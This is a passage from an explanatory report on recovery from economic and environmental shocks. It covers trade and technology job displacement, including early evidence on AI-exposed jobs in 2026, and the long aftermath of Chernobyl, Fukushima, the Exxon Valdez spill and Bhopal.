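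If they are right, the average place had replaced its lost jobs by 2007, six years earlier than the 2025 study suggests. That would mean places recovered quite fast, but it would change the conclusions about workers less, because workplace records count jobs without following the people who held them. A plant that turns into a design office may keep its engineers and let its machine operators go. The 2025 study, which does follow workers, finds that few moved from factory work into other jobs, at the same company or a new one. Many of the new service jobs were also in different towns, since companies often cut production in low-wage parts of the South and added design and marketing jobs in high-wage cities.

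Both groups of economists agree that Chinese imports explain about a quarter of the national fall in factory employment, and that places with few graduates did worst. The dispute therefore matters less for a place like Hickory than for the national average.

### What help achieved

Between 2000 and 2019, government payments in the exposed zones rose by only about a sixth of what residents lost from other sources. Most of the increase came from Social Security and Medicare, which people get when they retire or when a disability keeps them out of work. Payments from programs for poor households hardly rose. This aid mostly helped people stop working and did not bring their jobs back. Cheaper imports saved residents money, but even on generous estimates of those savings, Autor and colleagues conclude that average real incomes fell in a substantial share of zones.

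The United States also had a program for these workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. A termination clause took effect in July 2022, and the Department of Labor has not been able to admit new groups of workers since. People who got help may differ in other ways from people who did not, so it is hard to tell whether the program worked by comparing them. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) avoids this problem by using differences between the government investigators who decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified. Some investigators were more lenient than others, and cases were assigned to them almost at random, so some workers got help only because their case went to a lenient investigator.

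Hyman estimated that over ten years, workers who got help earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not. That average of $5,000 a year is a large gain for someone who has lost a factory job. But the yearly gain shrank over time and had disappeared by the end of the decade. Ten years of higher pay may cover the rest of a 55-year-old's career, while a 30-year-old would have decades of work left after the gain ended. Retraining seems to have been worthwhile, but it did not permanently restore most workers' earnings.

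The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did less for workers. Autor and colleagues report that they raised consumer prices without producing the promised factory jobs. Governments could also subsidize investment in struggling towns, but economists have done little research on whether this softens the effects of foreign competition. Some of the benefit would probably go to newcomers, who took most of the new jobs in the zones exposed to that competition. That may be good for the town, but a government that wants to help laid-off workers also needs to support them directly.

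### Deaths, families and votes

Some of the damage had little to do with pay. In the exposed areas, more working-age adults died from causes such as drug overdoses, and most of those who died from overdoses were men. More children grew up in poor, single-parent households. House prices and local tax revenue fell, and public services shrank with them, which probably made these towns less attractive to new employers. Most of this evidence ends around 2007, and Autor and colleagues list the long-term effects on health, crime and children as open questions. A recovery in local jobs cannot undo the deaths, and a childhood in poverty can affect someone's earnings long after that recovery.

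Areas exposed to Chinese competition also changed politically. In the United States, Autor and colleagues report, these areas elected more right-wing Republicans, who often unseated moderate Democrats. Exposed areas in Germany, France, Italy and other Western European countries also shifted to the right. American party politics alone is unlikely to explain this, since it happened under such different electoral systems. Lost income may not be the only reason either. Older white men without degrees, who had held many of the factory jobs, saw their pay stagnate while the workforce became more female and more diverse, and Autor and colleagues think both changes may have increased support for populists.

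Trade then became a national issue. The 2018 and 2019 tariffs did not bring back factory jobs, but voters in the places they protected became more likely to support Donald Trump in 2020. Consumers across the country paid higher prices because of the tariffs, including those in places that had never lost a factory to China.

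## How long do workers replaced by new technology take to recover?

Chinese imports hurt particular American towns, while a new machine can eliminate the same job in every town that adopts it. The machine also lets the country produce more with the same labor, so economists usually expect average pay to rise eventually. In industrial Britain, workers may have waited most of a century for that rise.

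### Wages in industrial Britain

Friedrich Engels complained in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Allen (2009) named the period after him because output per worker had grown much faster than real wages, meaning pay adjusted for prices. By Allen's figures, output per worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by 12 percent. Wages then began to catch up, growing by 123 percent over the next sixty years, compared with 90 percent for output per worker.

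| Years | Growth in output per worker (% a year) | Growth in real wages (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

At these rates, output per worker was about 69 percent higher in 1860 than in 1800, while real wages were only 29 percent higher. Wages were therefore nearly a quarter lower than if they had kept pace with output. They had closed almost all of the gap by 1900, but by then nearly everyone who was working in 1800 had died.

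Allen argues the delay came from industrialization itself. New inventions made machinery much more profitable, and the profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late 18th century to over 20 percent by the middle of the 19th. Owners invested much of that profit, and wages began to rise with output only once investment had caught up with the inventions. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen suspects these were incidental, because his model reproduces the pattern without them. They could still have made the delay longer.

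Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the pause was much milder. He recalculated the growth of output per worker from Allen's sources and got 39 percent instead of 46. He also points out that Allen's cost-of-living index gives a wage rise of 18 percent, not 12. With these changes, output per worker still grew about twice as fast as wages, compared with nearly four times as fast in Allen's headline figures.

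Crafts also distinguishes what a wage buys from what it costs the employer. Suppose a mill worker's pay stays the same while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread does not change. The worker can buy no more bread, but the mill owner must sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage. Something like this happened in Britain, where the prices of manufactured exports fell much faster than the prices of the things workers bought. Measured by its cost to employers, pay kept up with output fairly well. Crafts estimates that workers' share of national income rose from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44 percent.

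The wage data are in dispute too. Gregory Clark's series shows real wages rising by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, which would mean there was no pause in wage growth. A series by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf shows a 35 percent rise, which would mean there was barely one. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series to the one Allen used. If Allen and Crafts are right about wages, the average worker could buy only about 12 percent more in 1820 than in 1770. Crafts considers even that a good result, because in earlier centuries population growth as fast as Britain's would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

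Even an undisputed average would not show what happened to the people who lost their work. Before the spinning machines, about 700,000 people in Britain, most of them women, spun yarn by hand, according to *A historical episode of job destroying technology* in Past & Present. The factory districts created too few jobs to replace that work, and widespread unemployment lasted into at least the 1830s, more than sixty years after Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine. By then most of the original spinners had died or grown old.

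### Telephone operators after the dial

Following individual workers requires better records, which the American census provides. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. AT&T, the main telephone company and the country's largest employer, then began installing mechanical switches that let customers dial their own calls. It usually converted a small city all at once, eliminating most local operators' jobs.

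In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to find when cities converted to dial telephones. Similar cities often converted years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, while Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, did not convert until 1939. The study covers more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had converted by 1940.

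Feigenbaum and Gross tracked the operators by linking census records ten years apart. They used family trees from a genealogy website to follow women whose names changed when they married. They matched each operator with working women of similar age, race and family circumstances in her neighborhood. They then checked whether operators fared worse, relative to these neighbors, in cities that had converted than in cities that had not.

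Ten years later, women in the converted cities were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, a drop of roughly a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among the women who still worked, those in converted cities were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and typical pay in their occupations was about 5 percent lower. The pay figure may miss some of the loss, because it is based on what women in each occupation earned in 1940, not what the former operators themselves earned.

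These averages also include many women who would have left anyway. Only about four in ten women in the sample still had a job ten years later. The loss was greater for operators who had wanted to make a career of it. In 1933 the government's Women's Bureau reported on 78 women in two cities who had lost operator jobs. A year later the telephone company had rehired 18 of them and 33 had found work elsewhere, leaving about a third without a job.

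Women who came of age after the conversion did much better. The number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Because women usually held the job only briefly, this may have eliminated a first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of some age groups. But the share of young women with jobs did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, and some took lower-paid work in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign that employers found new uses for the available workers.

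The employment estimate only narrowly rules out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. Cities that depended on manufacturing, or that the Great Depression had hit hard, replaced fewer of the lost jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross also note that telephone automation affected a smaller share of jobs than AI might. Young women could become typists partly because telephone switches couldn't type, whereas AI may also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers would move into.

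### Shoemakers and their children

The operators' successors found other work within a few years, but the children of American shoemakers were still worse off because of a machine introduced four decades earlier. In 1860 the United States had more than 130,000 shoemakers, about 2 percent of its workers, and shoemaking was a skilled trade. In 1861 manufacturers began using the McKay stitcher, which let a less skilled worker sew soles 60 times faster than a craftsman could by hand.

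The machine's owner, Gordon McKay, licensed it in only a few places. By 1870, about 700 of the machines were in just 15 counties, but the factories there could send cheap shoes anywhere the railroads went. Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, measures each county's exposure by how cheaply the factories could ship shoes there. He then checks whether the gap between shoemakers and people in other trades in the same county widened more in more exposed counties.

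This design rules out many other explanations. The Civil War, for example, fell in the same decade, but if it had damaged a county's whole economy, it would have hurt other trades too. The design would still fail if something else hurt shoemakers in particular, and hurt them most in the exposed counties.

By 1870, shoemakers in the most exposed tenth of counties were 23 percentage points more likely to have left the trade than those in the least exposed tenth, an exit rate about 50 percent higher. They rarely moved away. Near the factories, some took jobs making shoes by machine, which paid less and usually didn't last. Elsewhere, many ended up in low-skilled work. The census recorded property only if it was worth more than $100. Among shoemakers above that threshold, those in the most exposed counties had 16 percent less property, a difference worth about 1.3 years of a shoemaker's wages.

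Shoemakers' children became less likely to follow their fathers into the trade. In the 1850s, 29 percent of those who reported an occupation were shoemakers themselves ten years later, but in the 1860s only 15 percent were. In the exposed counties, these children did not move into other skilled trades. They were less likely to stay in school, and many were still in lower-paid occupations in 1900.

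Cockriel estimates that shoemakers in the most exposed counties lost up to 2.2 years of wages, and their children up to 2.5 years. These figures are less certain than the census results, because few records of individual wages survive and he had to infer the losses from people's decisions to leave the trade. He puts the total loss at $66 million, close to his rough estimate of what the machine saved in production costs. Other people gained, because the new jobs went mostly to workers from poorer and less literate families, and shoes became cheaper.

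In English bootmaking, by contrast, men already in the trade seldom lost their jobs as it mechanized over the second half of the 19th century, but young men stopped entering it. Vipond (2024), in *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, used census records to show that about 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared, mainly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. Vipond concludes that the speed of adoption determines whether experienced workers or newcomers are harmed. If a technology spreads slowly, enough demand for the old skills remains to keep experienced workers busy, and newcomers have to look elsewhere. A sudden change, like the arrival of dial telephones, harms people already in the job.

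### American workers since 1980

More recent data include people's earnings. Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at Goldman Sachs, studied more than 20,000 Americans from two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. According to *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they identified the occupations that lost the most jobs to technology in each decade since 1980 and tracked workers who lost jobs in them.

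Over the next ten years, the real earnings of workers replaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other workers who lost a job because it was cut or the workplace closed. So about half of the 10-point gap came from losing a job to technology rather than for another reason.

Suppose two workers each earn $60,000. One keeps her job, and her real pay rises 20 percent over ten years, to $72,000. The other loses her job to technology, and her pay grows 10 percentage points less, to $66,000. The displaced worker earns more than she did before, but about 8 percent less than her old trend. The study may overstate the effect of technology, because employers often let weaker performers go first, and those workers might have had smaller raises anyway. Comparing them with other displaced workers partly corrects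 for this, so the 5-point gap from that comparison is a better estimate of technology's added effect.

Workers who lost jobs to technology took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new one, and their pay fell by over 3 percentage points more. This was mainly because they moved down into more routine jobs, since the technology had also reduced the value of their skills. People who lost a job this way between the ages of 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and they were less likely to be married at any given age.

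Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as other workers displaced by technology. They changed occupations more readily and more often moved into work that the new technology complemented. People who retrained within three years also had about 2 points more wage growth, though here too they may differ from those who did not retrain.

### Why automation layoffs wait for a recession

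Another Goldman economist, Joseph Briggs, found that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers whose jobs could be automated, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. One likely reason is that reorganizing costs less when business is slow. A busy firm loses sales while it installs new systems, and firing people while profits are high damages morale. In a slump, firms have spare capacity and urgently need to cut costs.

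Recessions are also the worst time to look for work. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that men who lost their jobs when US unemployment was above 8 percent lost twice as much in earnings as men who lost theirs when it was below 6 percent, according to Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021). In *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2018), Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury found that most of the earnings losses of people who lost jobs in the Great Recession came from lower hourly pay. Their hourly pay recovered slowly if at all, so finding full-time work again was not enough to restore their earnings.

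Recessions hurt workers who lost their jobs to technology more than other displaced workers. In Mei and Rindels's data, a recession widened the gap in time unemployed between the two groups by about three weeks, and the gaps in their risk of losing another job and of leaving the workforce by 5 percentage points each.

If AI follows this pattern, a good year is weak evidence of how many jobs it will eventually eliminate. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, November 2026) reported that Goldman regarded the layoffs as delayed and expected another year of little hiring and little firing. Skeptics suggested that managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If so, the jobs may be safer than the technology alone would imply. A recession would test both views, but it would also make it harder to tell jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to weak demand.

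### The first workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) is the most complete recent count of displaced workers. Its January 2026 survey found that 7.4 million Americans had lost jobs through closures, cuts or a lack of work in the previous three years, up from 6.3 million in the survey two years earlier. Among those who had held the job for at least three years, 66 percent were working again, about the same as in the previous survey. The rate was 73 percent for people aged 25 to 54 and 57 percent for those aged 55 to 64. But about 49 percent of those who went from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier.

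The Bureau's published reasons for job loss do not include technology, so these figures do not measure how much of the decline in pay was due to AI. A job market with little hiring could explain the lower pay on its own. Managers and professionals, many of whom use AI, returned to work at about the same rate as service workers. The rate rose to 77 percent for people who had lost jobs in the information industry.

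Employers cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that cuts attributed to AI since May 2023 had reached about 208,000 by October. That is small compared with the 7.4 million. The count also depends on what employers choose to say, and a company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI.

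In October, Mei used the same government survey to study more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Mei considers these effects about as large as those of earlier waves of technology. As in those waves, older workers had more trouble. The return to full-time work was delayed by about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people.

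Some of these people may have lost their jobs for reasons other than AI, because "AI-exposed" describes only the kind of job. The one-year figure is the less reliable of the two, because the survey took place in January 2026, when few people who had lost jobs since the start of 2025 could have been out of them for a full year. It is too early to know whether their pay will follow the ten-year path that Mei and Rindels found, and Goldman said it was also too early to compare the effects by education or region.

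Goldman's data, in which young people look fairly resilient, include only people who had a job to lose. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab studied hiring using records from the payroll company ADP. In August 2026 they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more left.

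The Stanford result resembles what happened to the English bootmakers more than what happened to the telephone operators. But Vipond followed the whole bootmaking occupation over decades, whereas the Stanford comparison covers only a few years and cannot by itself separate the effects of AI from those of other problems in the same occupations, such as a slump in technology hiring.

The 19 percent also does not mean that a fifth of these young people are out of work, because some may have taken jobs in less exposed occupations, as the young women who would have been operators did. Goldman reports that students are already moving toward majors that lead to such jobs. How much these young people lose depends on what those jobs pay and whether they offer chances to advance. A 2025 graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in official statistics. She does not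 appear in the displaced-worker survey, and programs for laid-off workers would not reach her.

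## How long do places take to recover from nuclear accidents, oil spills and chemical disasters?

A town that loses its factory still has its houses and land, and newcomers can move in. After a nuclear accident or a chemical leak, the land may be unsafe, and after an oil spill, the fish a town lives on may disappear. The speed of recovery then depends on how fast the contamination fades and how fast animals breed, as well as on jobs and money.

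### Chernobyl after 40 years

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. More than 300,000 people eventually had to leave their homes. The 2,600-square-kilometer exclusion zone around the plant remained uninhabited 40 years later (Fortune, 2026). Unlike residents of a bombed city, who can start rebuilding once the bombing stops, the people of the zone never had a date when they could return.

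Much of the land around Chernobyl has partly recovered by itself. *New danger at scarred nuclear plant* (The Star, 2026) reports that radiation is now close to normal across large parts of the exclusion zone, though some areas remain highly contaminated, especially around the destroyed reactor. Caesium-137, one of the main contaminants, has a half-life of 30 years, so about 60 percent of it has decayed since 1986. The plutonium near the reactor will last for thousands of years. Belarus, which received more of the fallout than any other country, has returned some of its abandoned farmland to use. Farmers there can spread potassium fertilizer to reduce the amount of caesium their crops take up.

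The destroyed reactor at Chernobyl needs constant care. In 2016 engineers slid a huge steel arch over the ruins, designed to contain the radioactive dust for 100 years. A drone hit it in February 2025. Workers patched the 15-square-meter hole, but the arch is no longer fully airtight, and a full repair could cost €500 million (RTÉ, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency has warned that the damage could significantly shorten the arch's life. Each welder can work near the reactor for only a few minutes or hours, so the repair requires many of them, and Ukraine is short of skilled workers after more than four years of war. Even a well-contained accident can become dangerous again if the country responsible for it faces war or another crisis.

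The best-established illness from Chernobyl among the general public is thyroid cancer in people exposed as children, but the psychological damage may have affected far more people. In *The Long-Run Consequences of Chernobyl* (2016), Alexander Danzer and Natalia Danzer linked a national survey of Ukrainians, taken about 20 years after the accident, to the fallout where each person had lived in 1986. They excluded the roughly 4 percent of people with high exposure. Wind and rain largely determined where the fallout landed, so people in more contaminated places should otherwise have been much like everyone else. Those people were less satisfied with their lives, more often depressed and more pessimistic about how long they would live, although their doses were too low to make most of them ill. The Danzers valued this loss of well-being at 2 to 6 percent of Ukraine's GDP a year, but that estimate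 depends on how one converts unhappiness into money, so it is less reliable than the psychological findings.

### Fukushima and the tsunami coast after 15 years

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 killed nearly 20,000 people in northeastern Japan and destroyed about 122,000 homes. The tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. It also devastated the coasts of Iwate and Miyagi, the prefectures to the north, which had no nuclear accident. Comparing them with Fukushima gives a rough idea of how much the contamination added to the recovery time.

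On Japan's tsunami coast, physical rebuilding took about ten years. A Reconstruction Agency (2026) briefing reports that Japan had finished all 29,654 planned public housing units for disaster victims by December 2020 and all 570 kilometers of planned reconstruction roads by December 2021. By the end of 2024, 99 percent of the fish processing plants whose owners wanted to reopen them were operating again. The government planned to complete the main work on the coast by March 2026 but will keep leading recovery in the areas hit by the nuclear accident for at least another five years.

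On 1 February 2026, 26,281 people were still evacuees from the disasters as a whole. The Reconstruction Agency (2026) separately counted 18,996 evacuees from Fukushima, 815 from Miyagi and 509 from Iwate living outside their home prefecture. The tsunami killed far more people in Miyagi and Iwate than in Fukushima, so tsunami damage cannot explain the gap.

These counts overstate the coast's recovery, because a family whose house washed away could leave the list by moving into public housing, even if it never returned to its old neighborhood. Many of the coastal towns were aging and shrinking before 2011 and have lost more residents since. Roads and buildings in Iwate and Miyagi have recovered faster than communities have.

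Most of Fukushima is no longer dangerous to live in. In Fukushima City, about 60 kilometers from the plant, radiation in the air fell from 1.91 microsieverts an hour in April 2011 to 0.11 in April 2025, about the same as in London. Radioactive decay and the removal of contaminated soil both contributed. In December 2025, evacuation orders still covered 2.2 percent of the prefecture, roughly 300 square kilometers, and five countries still restricted imports of Japanese food, down from 55.

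People have returned much more slowly than the radiation has fallen. Fukushima Prefecture (2026) counted about 160,000 evacuees in May 2012 and 22,625 in May 2026, but many of those no longer counted did not go home. Asia News Network's *Reopened municipalities in Japan’s Fukushima lure new residents* (2026) puts the population of the 11 evacuated municipalities at about 18,000, 20 percent of what it was before the accident. That is about 72,000 fewer people, more than three times the number still counted as evacuees. Some former residents have died, and many have settled where they fled to. Some of the 18,000 are newcomers, so fewer than 18,000 of the original residents have returned.

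*15 Years On* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that evacuees often cite the lack of medical care as a reason to stay away. This is hard to fix, because a clinic needs patients and older people will not move to a town without a clinic. Returning also becomes less attractive over time, as children grow up in their new towns and old houses decay. If an evacuation lasts ten years rather than one or two, most families may never return, whatever the radiation level.

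The plant itself is furthest from recovery. Workers have removed all the spent fuel from the storage pools of two damaged units, and people can now wear ordinary work clothes on about 96 percent of the site. But about 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris remain inside the three reactors, and two trial retrievals, in November 2024 and April 2025, brought out 0.88 grams in total. TEPCO, the company that owns the plant, has delayed the start of large-scale removal to fiscal 2037 or later, but the official plan still calls for decommissioning to finish between 2041 and 2051. To meet even the later date, TEPCO would have to remove roughly 60 tonnes a year, using methods that nobody has tried at that scale. It looks very unlikely to meet the 2051 target, so Fukushima's towns will have to attract residents while the cleanup continues.

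### Which wildlife came back after the Exxon Valdez spill?

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil, which reached more than 1,400 miles of coast. The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Restoration Plan* (2014) tracks 28 injured species, habitats and other resources. The council, which manages the settlement money for restoration, aims to return each one to the condition it would have been in without the spill, much as an economy might return to its old trend after a shock.

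| Year the council declared recovery | Years after the spill | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7 | Bald eagles |
| 1999 | 10 | River otters |
| 2002 | 13 | Common murres (a seabird), pink salmon, sockeye salmon, archaeological sites |
| 2006 | 17 | Harbor seals, common loons, cormorants, Dolly Varden (a fish) |
| 2014 | 25 | Sea otters, harlequin ducks, Barrow's goldeneyes (a duck), clams, mussels |
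| Not recovering in 2014 | – | Pacific herring, pigeon guillemots and marbled murrelets (seabirds), one group of killer whales |

Of the other nine resources, the council thought four had very likely recovered, classed four as still recovering and could not judge one. Some dates in the table are later than the actual recoveries because the council reviewed the list only every few years. Bald eagles, for example, had regained their old numbers by 1995 and common murres by 1997.

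How quickly a species recovered depended largely on where it lived and how fast it could breed. Harlequin ducks feed along the shore, where oil had soaked into the gravel, and tests showed they were still absorbing it in 2011. Dolly Varden had an advantage because fish from different streams mix and can restock a depleted population. A female killer whale has only four to six calves in her lifetime. One group, the AB pod, lost 14 of its 36 members in the first two years, including many young females, and will need decades to recover.

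Another group of killer whales, known as AT1, had 22 members before the spill and lost nine soon afterward. No calf has survived to join it since. The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council later reported that the group was down to six whales and heading for extinction. These whales are genetically distinct, so their extinction would be a permanent loss in a region that is otherwise recovering. The oil may not be the only cause of the decline, because the whales also carry high levels of industrial chemicals and the pesticide DDT.

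The cleanup also did damage. Crews washed beaches with high-pressure hot water, which killed clams and carried away the fine sand they live in. Clam numbers stayed low on some of these beaches until at least 1997. The washing also stripped away the seaweed that shelters many shore animals. When the seaweed grew back, the plants were all the same age and tended to die together, which made the shore less stable. Crews left the dense mussel beds alone to protect the animals that live in them, but some mussels then absorbed trapped oil for about ten years.

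It is hard to tell how much of a population's decline a spill caused. The herring population collapsed four years after the spill, ending a fishery worth about $8 million a year, according to the trade site Saving Seafood. Disease, a shortage of food and predation by whales may all have played a part, and scientists still dispute how much the oil contributed. The number of marbled murrelets fell by about 69 percent between 1989 and 2012, but the decline began before the spill and was no worse in oiled areas. The council's "not recovering" label therefore doesn't mean that oil is still holding the birds back.

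*Gulf Watch Alaska Long-Term Research and Monitoring of Marine Conditions* (Suryan and Hoffman, 2026) reports that Alaska reopened herring fishing in 2024 for the first time since 1999. The stock has been stable since 2021 but remains far smaller than in the 1980s. The Alaska Department of Fish and Game allowed a catch of 2,829 tons for spring 2026 but expected boats to take very little because of market conditions (*Prince William Sound Herring Announcement #1*, 2026). A fishery can lose its buyers while it is closed, and they may not return when the stock recovers.

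Suryan and Hoffman also find that the small amount of oil buried on some beaches has barely changed, and that ocean heatwaves since 2014 have altered the numbers of several injured species. After 37 years, nobody can say with much confidence what the sound would look like without the spill. The old trend therefore becomes less useful as a target the longer a recovery takes.

### Bhopal after four decades

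On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed thousands of people within days. Chemistry World's *Repercussions of Bhopal disaster found to echo on down through generations* reports that hundreds of thousands of survivors have had lasting health problems, including damage to their lungs, nerves and muscles.

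Researchers at the University of California, San Diego looked for harm from the Bhopal leak to people who were not yet born. They compared men who were in the womb at the time, and whose mothers lived within 100 kilometers of the city, with men born a few years earlier or later and with men from farther away. If the men born near Bhopal in 1985 did unusually badly compared with both groups, regional poverty could not easily explain it, because it would have affected their older and younger neighbors too.

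By the late 1990s, the exposed men were 1 percentage point more likely to have a disability that kept them from working, the BMJ Group reports. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, puts the gap at 2 points for those within 50 kilometers, as one would expect if the gas was responsible. In 2015, those who had never moved away had about two years less schooling than the comparison groups and a 27 times higher risk of cancer.

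The cancer figure is uncertain because the men were about 30 at the time, an age when cancer is rare, so a few extra cases could produce a very large ratio. People who stay near a disaster for 30 years may also be poorer or sicker than those who leave, which could exaggerate the harm. But earlier research cited by UC San Diego found four times as many miscarriages after the leak, and if the weakest babies were never born, the study underestimates the harm. The results are believable evidence of the direction of the effect, but not of its exact size.

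In 1989, less than five years after the Bhopal gas leak, Union Carbide paid the Indian government $470 million to settle all claims. Officials eventually recognized more than half a million victims, so the settlement came to less than $1,000 each. The government later asked for more money, but India's Supreme Court refused in 2023. Chemicals from the abandoned factory also polluted nearby families' groundwater, harming people who had never breathed the gas. The authorities did not burn the several hundred tonnes of toxic waste stored at the site until 2025, and the contaminated soil and water are still there. Bhopal's population has grown a great deal since the leak, so by the usual measures the city recovered long ago, although many of the people harmed never did.

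### Do accidents caused by people divide communities?

Many sociologists think accidents like these do more lasting social damage than natural disasters. *The Therapeutic Community Revisited* traces the idea that communities often pull together after a disaster to the work of Charles Fritz and Allen Barton in the 1960s and 1970s. Neighbors rescue one another, share food and shelter, and set old quarrels aside. The sociologist William Freudenburg argued in *Contamination, Corrosion and the Social Order* that technological disasters tend to produce a "corrosive community" instead, in which people turn on one another.

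He gave several reasons. People usually cannot see or smell contamination, and even good instruments may not show afterward who was exposed or how badly. Neighbors can therefore honestly disagree about whether the danger is real, as they did in Centralia, Pennsylvania, where a coal fire has burned under the town for decades. Those who want to leave need the danger recognized, while those who want to stay or sell their houses need it to be over. People can also blame a company for an accident, and its lawyers have every reason to dispute the harm. The sociologist Steven Picou told Yeoman (2010) that "There's never an 'all-clear'" after a technological disaster, whereas people usually stop blaming God for a natural disaster within a week.

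Picou and his colleagues based much of this on Cordova, a fishing town on Prince William Sound with no road access. Starting in 1989, they repeatedly surveyed randomly chosen households there. The town was unusually exposed because almost everyone's income depended on the fish, including the people who mended nets or repaired boats. Fishing permits worth $400,000 in 1988 were worth less than $70,000 by 2004. Many residents also sued Exxon, and their case lasted until 2009.

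The lawsuits seem to have made things worse. In a survey three and a half years after the spill, people who were suing reported more stress and saw more damage to the community than those who were not (Picou, Marshall and Gill, 2004, *Disaster, Litigation, And The Corrosive Community*). *Long-Term Community Impacts of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Picou and Martin, 2007) reports how often residents had unwanted thoughts and memories of the spill, on a scale from 0 to 35. Between 1991 and 2000, the average rose from 12.5 to 14.7 for people who were suing and went from 7.1 to 6.9 for those who were not. Working in fishing predicted higher stress in 1992, but by 2000 the only clear predictor was being part of the lawsuit.

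A lawsuit could plausibly do this. Plaintiffs had to keep proving how much the spill had hurt them while they waited for a payment they could not plan around. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, but the Supreme Court limited them to $507.5 million in 2008, and many plaintiffs got far less than they had hoped for. People who sued had usually also lost the most, though. The comparison accounts for whether someone worked in fishing but not for how much money they lost, so some of the gap probably reflects bigger losses.

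The evidence from other places is mixed. Picou and Martin cite a review of 177 disaster studies that found technological disasters more stressful than natural ones on average, but Picou, Marshall and Gill acknowledge that researchers disagree about how useful the distinction is. People are to blame for some of the harm in many natural disasters, too. After the 2011 tsunami killed 74 pupils at Okawa Elementary School in Miyagi, the families of 23 of them sued the local authorities for failing to evacuate the children, and the case lasted until 2019. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005 because levees failed, and residents spent years in court over the failures.

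Even in Cordova, people who were not suing had fairly low and stable stress scores, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the accident damaged social ties across the whole town. The contrast between Fukushima and the tsunami coast does not settle the matter either, because evacuation orders and missing clinics, rather than conflict between neighbors, explain much of why people stayed away.

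The cause of a disaster probably affects recovery less than whether the danger clearly ends and whether victims soon get a fair settlement. A storm usually passes within days, and insurance or public aid often pays for much of the damage without a trial. Contamination can last for decades, and victims may have to prove in court that it harmed them. Governments can help by publishing a standard for when a place is safe and by paying victims without a long trial. *Technological Disasters, Litigation Stress, And The Use Of Alternative Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* argues for settling such claims outside the courts. However, Bhopal's victims got a settlement within five years that was so small they were still fighting over it more than 30 years later.

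## What decides whether recovery takes years or decades, or never comes?

The recoveries described so far took from two years to longer than a working life. Comparing them does not show why some took longer, because shocks such as a banking crisis and an oil spill differ in so many ways. Wartime bombing and soil erosion allow better comparisons because they hit some places much harder than similar ones, and researchers have traced the effects over decades.

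### Cities bombed in the Second World War

American bombers targeted 66 Japanese cities, most heavily in the last five months of World War II. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein asked whether such bombing permanently changes a city's size. It could if people and firms settle in a city mainly because others are already there, since a city that empties out would lose its main attraction and might stay small. A city that owes its size to a harbor or a river plain would still have that advantage after the bombing.

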